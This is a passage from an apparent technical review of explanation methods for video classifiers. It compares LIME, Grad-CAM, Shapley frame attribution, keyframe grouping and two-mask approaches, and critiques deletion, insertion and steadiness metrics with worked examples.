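Video RISE's lead on average drop is hard to interpret. Gaya-Morey and colleagues suspect that the measure favours maps that blur less of the video. A map that gave every pixel the highest score would explain nothing, but it would have a perfect drop of zero because none of the video would be blurred.

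On the highest-point measure, the best result was 53 percent (16 of 30 videos), for Video SOS on one network. The standard error is about 9 percentage points, so most of the differences on this measure could be chance. Average overlap stayed below 20 percent for every method and network. Both measures test plausibility. In a clip of cricket bowling, several methods marked the wicket, which is good evidence for the class but lies outside the box around the bowler. Gaya-Morey and colleagues conclude that such measures are better for comparing networks than for comparing explanations.

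None of these tests changes the order of the frames, so Video LIME's lead doesn't show that it could explain the difference between the two cup clips.

### Why finer regions make explanations less repeatable

Hiley and colleagues warned in 2019 that LIME's instability would carry over to any 3D segmentation. One reason is that video has more regions. If an image needs 100 superpixels, a 16-frame clip with each frame cut as finely has 1,600 regions. LIME then has more coefficients to fit than its default 1,000 copies, so without a penalty many different sets of coefficients fit equally well.

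Smaller regions tend to have smaller effects, so their order can be unstable even with enough copies for a unique fit. In the earlier example, the coefficients of two regions differed by 0.01. With a misfit of 0.1 and 1,000 copies, two runs disagreed on their order 23 percent of the time. Suppose we cut each region into four pieces along the time axis, the pieces share its effect equally, and the misfit stays the same. The coefficients of two pieces from different regions then differ by only 0.0025, and two runs disagree on their order about 48 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected by chance.

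The earlier formula for the standard error implies that a difference a quarter as large needs 16 times as many copies, or 16,000, to bring disagreement back to 23 percent. Using five copies per region would only quadruple the number. REVEX limits computation by using about 200 regions for the whole clip, but this gives less detail about where and when the evidence occurs. The comparison did not measure agreement between runs.

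### Is a steady map a good sign?

Uchiyama and colleagues consider it an advantage that AOSA's maps change smoothly over time, which seems reasonable because most scenes do too. But maps can also be smooth regardless of what happens in the clip. In the same study, the Grad-CAM maps for R3D came from a grid with 4 × 4 cells in space and only one in time, so every frame received the same map.

A map that does not depend on the video can do fairly well on a removal test. Trędowicz and colleagues included a control called Centre, which gives the most weight to the middle without using the network or the class. On Something-Something V2, its insertion score minus its deletion score for regions of the picture was 0.101, about half the 0.205 of Integrated Gradients and well above the −0.031 of a random map. When the test removed whole frames instead, Centre scored about zero.

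Noh and Chan (2026), in *A Quantitative Evaluation Framework for Temporal Explainability in Echocardiographic Video Segmentation*, propose ways to measure how steady a map is. Their networks do not classify videos. They outline the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, in ultrasound recordings. Noh and Chan drew Grad-CAM maps $H_1,\dots,H_T$ for five frames at a time and calculated four measures:

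- Saliency consistency is the average correlation between the maps of neighbouring frames, $C=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_t \mathrm{corr}(H_t,H_{t+1})$.
- Centroid motion is the average distance that the map's centre of mass moves between frames.
- Temporal overlap is the Jaccard overlap between the highest-scoring 20 percent of neighbouring maps.
- Mask overlap is the share of the heatmap that falls inside the ventricle, which measures plausibility rather than steadiness.

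The cup clip shows why steadiness can be misleading. Suppose the picture is divided into three cells and a correct map marks only the cell that contains the cup. As the cup moves from cell to cell, the maps for consecutive frames have a correlation of −0.5, and their centre of mass moves by one cell per frame. A map that marks the middle cell in every frame scores better on both measures, with a correlation of 1 and no movement.

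Noh and Chan compared a U-Net, which processes one frame at a time, with a version that combines five frames through a recurrent layer. The table gives saliency consistency for neighbouring frames and for frames ten apart.

| Network and layer | Neighbouring frames | Frames ten apart |
|---|---|---|
| U-Net, final layer | 0.991 | 0.890 |
| Recurrent network, before it combines the frames | 0.179 | 0.105 |
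| Recurrent network, after it combines the frames | 0.309 | 0.267 |
| Recurrent network, late decoder layer | 0.997 | 0.918 |

All the networks outlined the ventricle about equally well. Noh and Chan acknowledge that they can't tell why the maps from the inner layers vary so much. The evidence the network uses may change from frame to frame, or Grad-CAM may be unstable.

The high consistency values are ambiguous too. The U-Net can't use motion, yet its maps have a consistency of 0.991, probably because neighbouring ultrasound frames look almost the same. Noh and Chan produced the late decoder layer's maps by rerunning the recurrent network for each target frame, using a five-frame window around it. Neighbouring windows share four frames, which helps to keep the maps alike. The inner-layer maps all come from a single run, so part of the gap between layers may come from this difference in procedure.

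Noh and Chan suggest comparing the maps with an independent measure of the heart's motion, such as optical flow. This would show whether the maps move with the heart, but not whether the network uses the regions they mark. A removal test would check that more directly. If the map marks region A in one frame and region B in the next, hiding A should damage the prediction more than hiding B in the first frame, and less in the second. If it does, the evidence the network uses probably moved. For methods with random masks, such as Video LIME, the map should also change more between frames than between runs on the same clip.

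### When the evidence lies between frames

Each frame of a deepfake video can look convincing while the lighting or the shape of the face shifts unnaturally from one frame to the next. Suppose the distance between the eyes is 60 pixels in one frame and 64 in the next, although the head has not moved. Either distance is normal by itself. Changing the first to 64 or the second to 60 removes the jump, so a method that alters one frame at a time gives both frames full credit, and Shapley values give each frame half. Neither set of scores shows that the problem is the difference between the frames.

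*Interpretable Deepfake Detection in Videos via Explicit Forensic Features and Temporal Modeling* (Benhama, Allili and Hamadene, 2026) presents a detector for such inconsistencies. It follows one face through 20 consecutive frames, or 0.8 seconds, and describes each frame with 68 measurements of colour and lighting, skin texture, facial geometry, and traces of image compression. An LSTM, a kind of recurrent network, processes the measurements in order and gives the probability that the face is fake. Accuracy was between 91 and 98 percent on four datasets, and 89.4 percent on WildDeepfake, a collection of internet videos not used for training.

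Benhama and colleagues argue that the detector needs no added explanation because its measurements have a physical meaning. These measurements are easier to understand than pixels, but the layers the paper describes contain about 152,000 weights, and nobody can follow how those weights turn 1,360 measurements into a decision.

The paper's main evidence about what the detector uses comes from leaving out one family of measurements at a time. On WildDeepfake, accuracy fell to 85.4 percent without the compression measurements, 85.8 without colour and lighting, 86.7 without texture and 87.2 without geometry. The order was the same on a second dataset. Each family therefore improves accuracy on average, but these figures would not show a person accused of posting a fake which measurements, in which frames, led to the verdict on their video.

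The figures also don't establish that the detector relies on changes over time, since a single frame can contain traces of compression. Benhama and colleagues did not report a test with the frames reordered. If shuffling the 20 frames barely reduced accuracy, the detector would be relying mostly on individual frames, despite its recurrent design. A large drop would be harder to interpret, because shuffling a real video also creates jumps between frames that could make it look fake.

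## Separating which frames matter from which regions matter

A heatmap over a whole clip has one score for each region in each frame. Suppose a clip has two frames, with a cup on the left in the first and on the right in the second. One toy classifier outputs the share of frames in which the cup is visible, so it uses only the cup's appearance. Another outputs 1 if the cup is visible in two different places and 0 otherwise, so it depends on movement. Both classifiers output 1 for the intact clip.

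If we explain these outputs by painting out the cup in one frame or both, the cup gets a Shapley value of 1/2 in each frame for either classifier. The two heatmaps are identical, so a user can't tell from them which classifier depends on movement.

We can tell the classifiers apart with a different alteration, replacing the second frame with a copy of the first so that the cup stays still. The first classifier still outputs 1, but the second's output drops to 0. This is temporal freezing, which removes a frame by replacing it with a copy of a nearby kept frame.

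### Earlier attempts

*Discriminating Spatial and Temporal Relevance in Deep Taylor Decompositions* used an early form of freezing. Its method repeats one frame for the length of the clip, explains the network's output for this still video, and subtracts the resulting heatmap from the original. The remainder should be the evidence from movement. *Explaining Motion Relevance for Activity Recognition in Video Deep Learning Models*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, lists this method's faults. The subtraction can leave negative scores, the network was not trained on such still videos, and the amount of computation grows with the number of frames.

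The follow-up proposes selective relevance, which needs no altered clips. It takes a heatmap, measures how fast each score changes over time, and keeps only the positions where the change exceeds a threshold. The filter is applied to the heatmap because filtering the video would also mark movement that the network does not use.

The researchers tested the filter on 1,010 UCF101 videos with a threshold of four standard deviations. Filtering raised the share of highlighted positions that coincided with optical flow from 28 to 41 percent for deep Taylor decomposition, a form of layer-wise relevance propagation, and from 28 to 36 percent for Grad-CAM. The researchers concluded that the network relied mostly on static context because the filter kept only about 10 percent of the total relevance for deep Taylor decomposition and 3 percent for Grad-CAM.

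Those percentages depend on the threshold, which the researchers advise choosing separately for each dataset. Grad-CAM's map also had only two time steps for 16 frames, so its scores could hardly change over time. A more basic problem is that selective relevance would mark the highlighted spot as motion even for the cup classifier that uses only appearance, because the spot moves with the cup in both classifiers' heatmaps.

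Gaya-Morey and colleagues describe their earlier method, which runs LIME separately over space and time. It hides cells of a grid in one set of altered copies and moments of the clip in another, then merges the two explanations. With a 7 × 7 grid and 16 frames, LIME would fit 49 + 16 = 65 coefficients instead of 784. But 65 coefficients can't show that a cell matters in one frame and not in the next. This may be why they report worse results when the video changes more over time.

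### Dividing the credit among frames

*Play Fair* (Price and Damen, 2020) measures how much each frame, rather than each region, contributes to the classifier's decision. It assigns each frame a Shapley value, based on shorter versions of the clip that keep the remaining frames in their original order.

Most video networks expect a fixed number of frames, so something has to stand in for the missing ones. Price and Damen decided against substitutes because a network may respond strangely to duplicated frames. They instead trained a separate small model for each clip length up to eight frames, using features that the network had already extracted from each frame, and averaged the outputs:

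$$f(X) = \mathbb E_s\Bigl[\mathbb E_{X'\mid s}\bigl[f^s(X')\bigr]\Bigr] .$$

Here $X'$ is a selection of $s$ frames from the clip $X$, and $f^s$ is the model for clips of that length. For an empty clip, the output is the class's frequency in the training data. Computing exact values for a 49-frame video would take about $10^{14}$ evaluations, but sampling reduces this to 49,000.

Price and Damen compared their attribution scores with Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM on Something-Something V2. The correlations were 0.85 and 0.89 for a network that averages its frame scores, but 0.60 and 0.56 for one that relates frames to one another. This fits the earlier finding that attribution methods disagree mainly where parts of the input interact.

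In eight-frame clips, about four frames on average lowered the score of the correct class. Discarding the four frames with the lowest Shapley values raised accuracy by 20 percent, compared with 8 percent using Grad-CAM's ranking and 7 percent using Integrated Gradients'. This method can't improve a classifier in practice, because the ranking requires knowing the correct class. The comparison also favours the Shapley values, because they come from the same variable-length model that the test uses.

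Shapley values become harder to interpret when frames repeat the same evidence. Suppose a clip of someone closing a cupboard has four nearly identical frames with the door open and one with it shut. The classifier outputs 1 if it receives the shut-door frame and at least one open-door frame, and 0 otherwise. If we add the frames in random order, the shut-door frame changes the output to 1 unless it comes first, so its value is 4/5. A given open-door frame changes the output to 1 only if it comes second, right after the shut-door frame, so its value is 1/20.

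The four open-door frames therefore get 0.2 between them, although the classifier needs an open door just as much as a shut one. With eight open-door frames, their total would fall to 0.11, so a higher frame rate alone can change the explanation. If the open-door frames counted as a single unit, each stage of the action would get 1/2. Price and Damen acknowledge that their method does not account for similarity between frames.

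### One keyframe for each group

Wijayasingha (2026), in *MoCKEFA*, a single-author preprint, groups neighbouring frames before dividing the credit. The model's own output decides which frames belong together:

1. Replace the first two frames with two copies of the first, then with two copies of the second. The frame that lowers the model's confidence less becomes the keyframe.
2. Add the next frame to the group, and test whether the current keyframe or the new frame is the better replacement for the whole group.
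3. Continue until even the better replacement lowers confidence by more than a chosen threshold. Then close the group and start another at the next frame.

Confidence here is the gap between the highest class score and the average of the next three. The method forms each group with the rest of the clip intact, so earlier groups do not influence later ones. The drawback is that the combined effect of all the replacements is known only at the end.

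Each keyframe then counts as one player in the Shapley calculation, and temporal freezing fills in for missing keyframes. In an example from the preprint, 12 frames form six groups, and the number at each position identifies the keyframe there.

| Version of the clip | Keyframe at each position |
|---|---|
| All groups present | 1 1 2 3 3 3 3 4 5 5 5 6 |
| Group 3 removed | 1 1 2 – – – – 4 5 5 5 6 |
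| Filled from the past | 1 1 2 2 2 2 2 4 5 5 5 6 |
| Filled from the future | 1 1 2 4 4 4 4 4 5 5 5 6 |
| Filled half from each | 1 1 2 2 2 4 4 4 5 5 5 6 |

Another option is to average the model's outputs for the past and future fills. Interpolating between the frames on either side would produce smoother videos, but it could reconstruct a ball's position and so restore evidence the test was meant to remove.

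Wijayasingha objects that Price and Damen's scores describe the specially built variable-length model, not the original one. Both this criticism and Price and Damen's worry about duplicated frames are fair. The preprint compares fills by removing one random group from each clip and measuring how far the network's internal representation of the clip moves. The average distance was about 0.009 with freezing and 0.012 with black frames on UCF101, and about 0.012 and 0.014 on Something-Something V2. Freezing disturbs the network less than black frames do, but a fill that left all the evidence in place would disturb it least, so a small distance doesn't prove that a fill removes evidence well.

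The number of keyframes needed depends on the dataset. With the loosest threshold, UCF101 clips needed an average of 3.7 keyframes, and 98 percent of the clips kept their predicted class. Something-Something V2 clips needed 5.9, and only 89 percent kept their class. With a stricter threshold, the Something-Something V2 clips needed 11.9 keyframes, and 97 percent kept their class. The two datasets were tested with different networks, but the difference is what we would expect if actions that depend on movement are harder to reduce to a few stills.

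The preprint then calculates deletion scores (lower is better) by removing one keyframe at a time and filling the gaps by freezing. The Shapley values in the table are the preprint's approximations for both datasets.

| Order of removal | UCF101 | Something-Something V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values of keyframes | 0.646 | 0.340 |
| Shapley values of single frames | 0.663 | 0.380 |
| Occlusion | 0.681 | 0.439 |
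| Grad-CAM | 0.692 | 0.477 |
| First keyframe to last | 0.674 | 0.441 |
| Last keyframe to first | 0.697 | 0.402 |
| Random | 0.69 | 0.46 |

Keyframe values did best on both datasets. Some of that advantage comes from the test, which removes the same groups as the method and fills the gaps in a similar way. The preprint scored the single-frame methods by averaging their results over each group, although those methods were not designed for groups.

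On Something-Something V2, removing keyframes from last to first, an order that uses no explanation, did better than Occlusion and Grad-CAM. Removing keyframes from one end freezes a growing stretch of the clip and cuts the action short, while random removal often leaves the action's beginning and end in place. Anyone who tests a frame ranking on video should therefore compare it with simple orders like these as well as with random ones.

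Wijayasingha notes that a fixed threshold does not suit every video and that grouping takes a lot of computation. The method also gives no information about regions within a frame.

### A mask for regions and a mask for frames

*Disentangling Where and When* uses two masks to explain a clip. The region mask $M_a$ has a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel in every frame, and the frame mask $M_m$ has one value per frame. The classifier stays fixed. On the kitchen datasets, it has separate outputs for the verb and the noun of an action, such as "put down" and "plate".

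The method first blurs everything outside the region mask:

$$x^{\text{app}} = M_a\odot x + (1-M_a)\odot\tilde x ,$$

where $x$ is the clip and $\tilde x$ is a heavily blurred copy. It then keeps the frames whose mask value exceeds 0.5 and freezes the others:

$$\hat x_t = \begin{cases} x^{\text{app}}_t & \text{if frame } t \text{ is kept}\\ x^{\text{app}}_{j(t)} & \text{if frame } t \text{ is frozen,}\end{cases}$$

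where $j(t)$ is the nearest kept frame. In one clip of someone pouring water, the mask keeps frames 3 and 6 out of frames 0 to 7. The classifier then receives the frames 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 6, 6, 6.

For each clip, the method adjusts both masks together in 500 small steps, which take about 12 seconds. A choice between keeping and freezing has no slope for the optimisation to follow. The method therefore makes the hard choice when it runs the classifier, but uses the slopes of a softer version, in which several frames blend together, to improve the masks. It minimises

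$$\mathcal L = -\log p_{\text{noun}} - \log p_{\text{verb}} + \lambda_A L_{\text{area}}^{a} + \lambda_M L_{\text{area}}^{m} + \lambda_S L_{\text{smooth}} + \lambda_D L_{\text{sep}} ,$$

where the $\lambda$s set the importance of each term:

- **Prediction.** The first two terms are small if the altered clip still gets the original noun and verb. The noun term is meant to guide the region mask and the verb term the frame mask.
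- **Area.** Each mask has a budget, the largest share of pixels or frames it should keep. The method sorts the mask values and penalises only those above a target of ones up to the budget and zeros after it.
- **Smoothness.** This term favours connected regions over scattered pixels.
- **Separation.** The term $L_{\text{sep}}$ is the average of $M_a(1-M_m)$ over all pixels and frames. It penalises sharp regions in frozen frames, since the classifier never receives those regions.

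The area term penalises only mask values in regions beyond the budget. STEP, an earlier method that learns one mask over space and time, also penalises values below 1 within the budget, so its optimisation tends to fill the budget even if fewer regions are enough. Suppose five regions have mask values of 0.9, 0.2, 0.1, 0 and 0, and the budget is two regions. STEP compares these values with a target of 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, which gives an average squared error of 0.132, mostly because the second region is only at 0.2. The newer penalty counts only the excess of 0.1 in the third region and gives 0.002.

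### Testing each mask separately

The researchers also test the masks separately. For regions, they leave the frozen frames unchanged, blur or restore pixels in order of importance, and track the noun's probability. For frames, they start with the clip blurred by the region mask, freeze or unfreeze frames in order of importance, and track the verb's probability. They also count how often the classifier gives its original top answer when shown only the evidence the masks keep.

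They compared the method with STEP and with Extremal Perturbation, another method that learns a single mask. To compare the methods on frames, they added a frame mask to each of these two. The table gives the results for TSM, a convolutional video network. EPIC-Kitchens-55 and EGTEA Gaze+ contain kitchen videos filmed from the cook's viewpoint.

| Dataset and method | Region deletion (lower is better) | Frame deletion (lower is better) | Frame insertion (higher is better) | Frames kept | Answers that survive on kept frames |
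|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EPIC-Kitchens-55** | | | | | |
| Extremal Perturbation, extended | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 62% | 33% |
| STEP, extended | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 90% | 65% |
| Two masks | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.66 | 25% | 98% |
| **EGTEA Gaze+** | | | | | |
| Extremal Perturbation, extended | 0.41 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 62% | 87% |
| STEP, extended | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 82% | 96% |
| Two masks | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.79 | 38% | 99% |
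| **Something-Something V2** | | | | | |
| Extremal Perturbation, extended | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 64% | 55% |
| STEP, extended | 0.15 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 87% | 93% |
| Two masks | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 22% | 13% |

On EPIC-Kitchens, the two-mask method kept about two of eight frames, and the answer stayed the same for 98 percent of clips. The region mask kept 10 percent of the pixels, compared with 66 percent for ordinary STEP. These results are good if the goal is a short explanation, but the method optimises the masks to preserve the answer.

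The lead in frame deletion, 0.21 against 0.50, is harder to interpret because the frame test starts from a clip in which the separation term has already removed sharp regions from the discarded frames. When the tester freezes the kept frames, most of the frames left to copy from are blurred. The verb's probability can then fall because the classifier has little sharp content left, even if it never used the movement. STEP leaves about 70 percent of the pixels sharp on EPIC-Kitchens, so a frozen frame usually has a sharp replacement. On EGTEA, adding the separation term lowered frame deletion from 0.48 to 0.08, which is consistent with this concern. Starting every method from the same unblurred clip would show how much of the lead comes from choosing better frames.

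On Something-Something V2, Extremal Perturbation did better than the two-mask method on region deletion. More seriously, the frames that the two-mask method kept preserved only 13 percent of the original answers. Its region mask preserved 93 percent, so the problem lies mainly with the frames. With a second network, TimeSformer, the two-mask method had the lowest deletion scores on all three datasets, but its kept frames still preserved only 41 percent of the answers on Something-Something V2.

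A useless mask can also get a low deletion score. If the kept frames already fail to support the answer, the classifier's confidence is low to begin with and can't fall much further. When the researchers weakened the separation term on 20 clips from Something-Something V2, frame deletion fell to an apparently excellent 0.026, but frame insertion fell to 0.042 because the frame mask had collapsed. They accept that a low deletion score alone is not evidence of a good explanation. The 13 percent figure is therefore a better guide to what the frame mask achieved there than the deletion score of 0.11.

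### Why insertion scores favour large masks

The two-mask method often does worse on insertion, which *Disentangling Where and When* attributes to the size of the method's masks. Masks with values close to 0 or 1 do not rank the pixels they leave out, so the insertion test restores those pixels in an arbitrary order.

Suppose a small mask marks the most important 10 percent of a clip's pixels, and a large mask ranks those same pixels first but also marks another 40 percent that help a little. With either mask, confidence reaches 0.6 once the first 10 percent are restored. If the insertion test follows the large mask, it restores the other helpful pixels next, and confidence rises steadily to 0.9 by the halfway point and stays there. The small mask leaves the remaining pixels unranked, so the test restores them at random and confidence reaches 0.9 only when the clip is complete. The large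 mask's insertion score is therefore 0.075 higher, although both masks rank the same pixels as most important. Their deletion scores are the same if removing those pixels reduces confidence to zero.

Crediting the large mask is a bias if the user wants the shortest explanation that works, but not if the user wants every helpful pixel.

The paper proves a lower bound on the large mask's advantage,

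$$\text{Ins}_2 - \text{Ins}_1 \ge \tfrac12\,\sigma\,(a_2-a_1)^2 ,$$

where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the shares of the clip that the masks mark, and $\sigma$ is the slowest rate at which the large mask's additional pixels raise confidence. The proof assumes that pixels outside the small mask add nothing until the clip is complete. This is hard to combine with the assumption that some of the same pixels help when the large mask restores them.

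An experiment with artificial masks is more convincing. The researchers took a fixed share of each mask's pixels from a gradient ranking and chose the rest at random. When 90 percent of the pixels came from the ranking, enlarging the masks from 5 to 60 percent of the clip raised insertion from 0.314 to 0.505. Deletion improved much less, falling from 0.242 to 0.218. Insertion scores are therefore easiest to compare between masks of similar size.

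### Do the masks separate appearance from movement?

The method separates the roles of the two masks less cleanly than their names suggest. The verb and noun prediction terms depend on the same altered clip, so each can change both masks. The researchers measured the gradients on 200 EGTEA clips. For the region mask, the median gradient from the verb term was 0.85 times the gradient from the noun term. For the frame mask, the median gradient from the noun term was 1.23 times the gradient from the verb term. A region may therefore be highlighted because it supports the verb.

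Using separate prediction terms for nouns and verbs helps somewhat. When the researchers replaced the two terms with a single blended one on 50 clips, region deletion worsened from 0.128 to 0.152 and frame deletion from 0.234 to 0.285, but most of the performance remained. The difference between the masks may therefore come more from how they alter the clip, by blurring or freezing it, than from the difference between nouns and verbs.

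Something-Something V2 has a single label for each action, so classifiers trained on it have no separate noun and verb outputs. The method adds a term that rewards the frame mask for resembling the amount of optical flow in each frame. On 50 clips, the correlation between the mask and the flow was 0.37 with this term and −0.21 without it. Because the term steers the mask towards frames with a lot of movement, a mask that favours those frames is poor evidence that the classifier uses movement.

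The flow term also affects how much of the clip the mask keeps. In the 50-clip comparison, the mask with the term kept 67 percent of frames, and the network's answer stayed the same for 46.5 percent of clips. Without the term, those figures were 38 and 17.5 percent. The main results for the same network, 22 and 13 percent, are closer to those without the term. The paper lists the same flow weight for both experiments and does not explain the difference.

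The researchers write that freezing reduces movement to zero, but this is true only if every position shows the same frame. In the clip of someone pouring water, one jump remains between frame 3 and frame 6. A classifier might infer the action from the hand's positions before and after the jump, or respond to the jump itself, which no real video would contain. If a mask kept only the first and last frames of the cup pushed across the table, the direction of the push would still be clear.

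A frame can also matter for reasons unrelated to movement. If a plate is visible in only one frame, freezing that frame removes the plate from the video, so even a classifier that ignores movement would need that frame. The frame mask shows which frames the prediction depends on, but a tester would have to reorder the kept frames and run the classifier again to find out whether their order matters.

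### A possible shortcut for "wash"

The frame mask can still help find problems. The researchers grouped 200 EGTEA clips by predicted verb and looked for actions that seem to require movement but whose masks keep very few frames. For "wash", the mask kept an average of 0.8 of the eight frames, while the classifier was about 90 percent confident. The classifier may recognise washing from a sink and running water, regardless of what the hands are doing.

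The evidence comes from only five clips. The masks kept an average of 0.8 frames per clip, or four in total, so at least one clip had no kept frame. In such a clip, the freezing formula copies from discarded frames, selected by their small remaining mask values. Different positions may copy different frames, so some movement could remain.

The researchers present the shortcut as a hypothesis and propose two tests that do not depend on the frame mask. The first fills the entire clip with copies of the frame that the region mask marks most strongly. If the classifier still predicts "wash" with high confidence, it does not need movement to recognise washing in that clip. The second keeps the sink, water and hands visible but changes how the hands move, so that they no longer make a washing movement. If the classifier still predicts "wash", the shortcut becomes much more likely.
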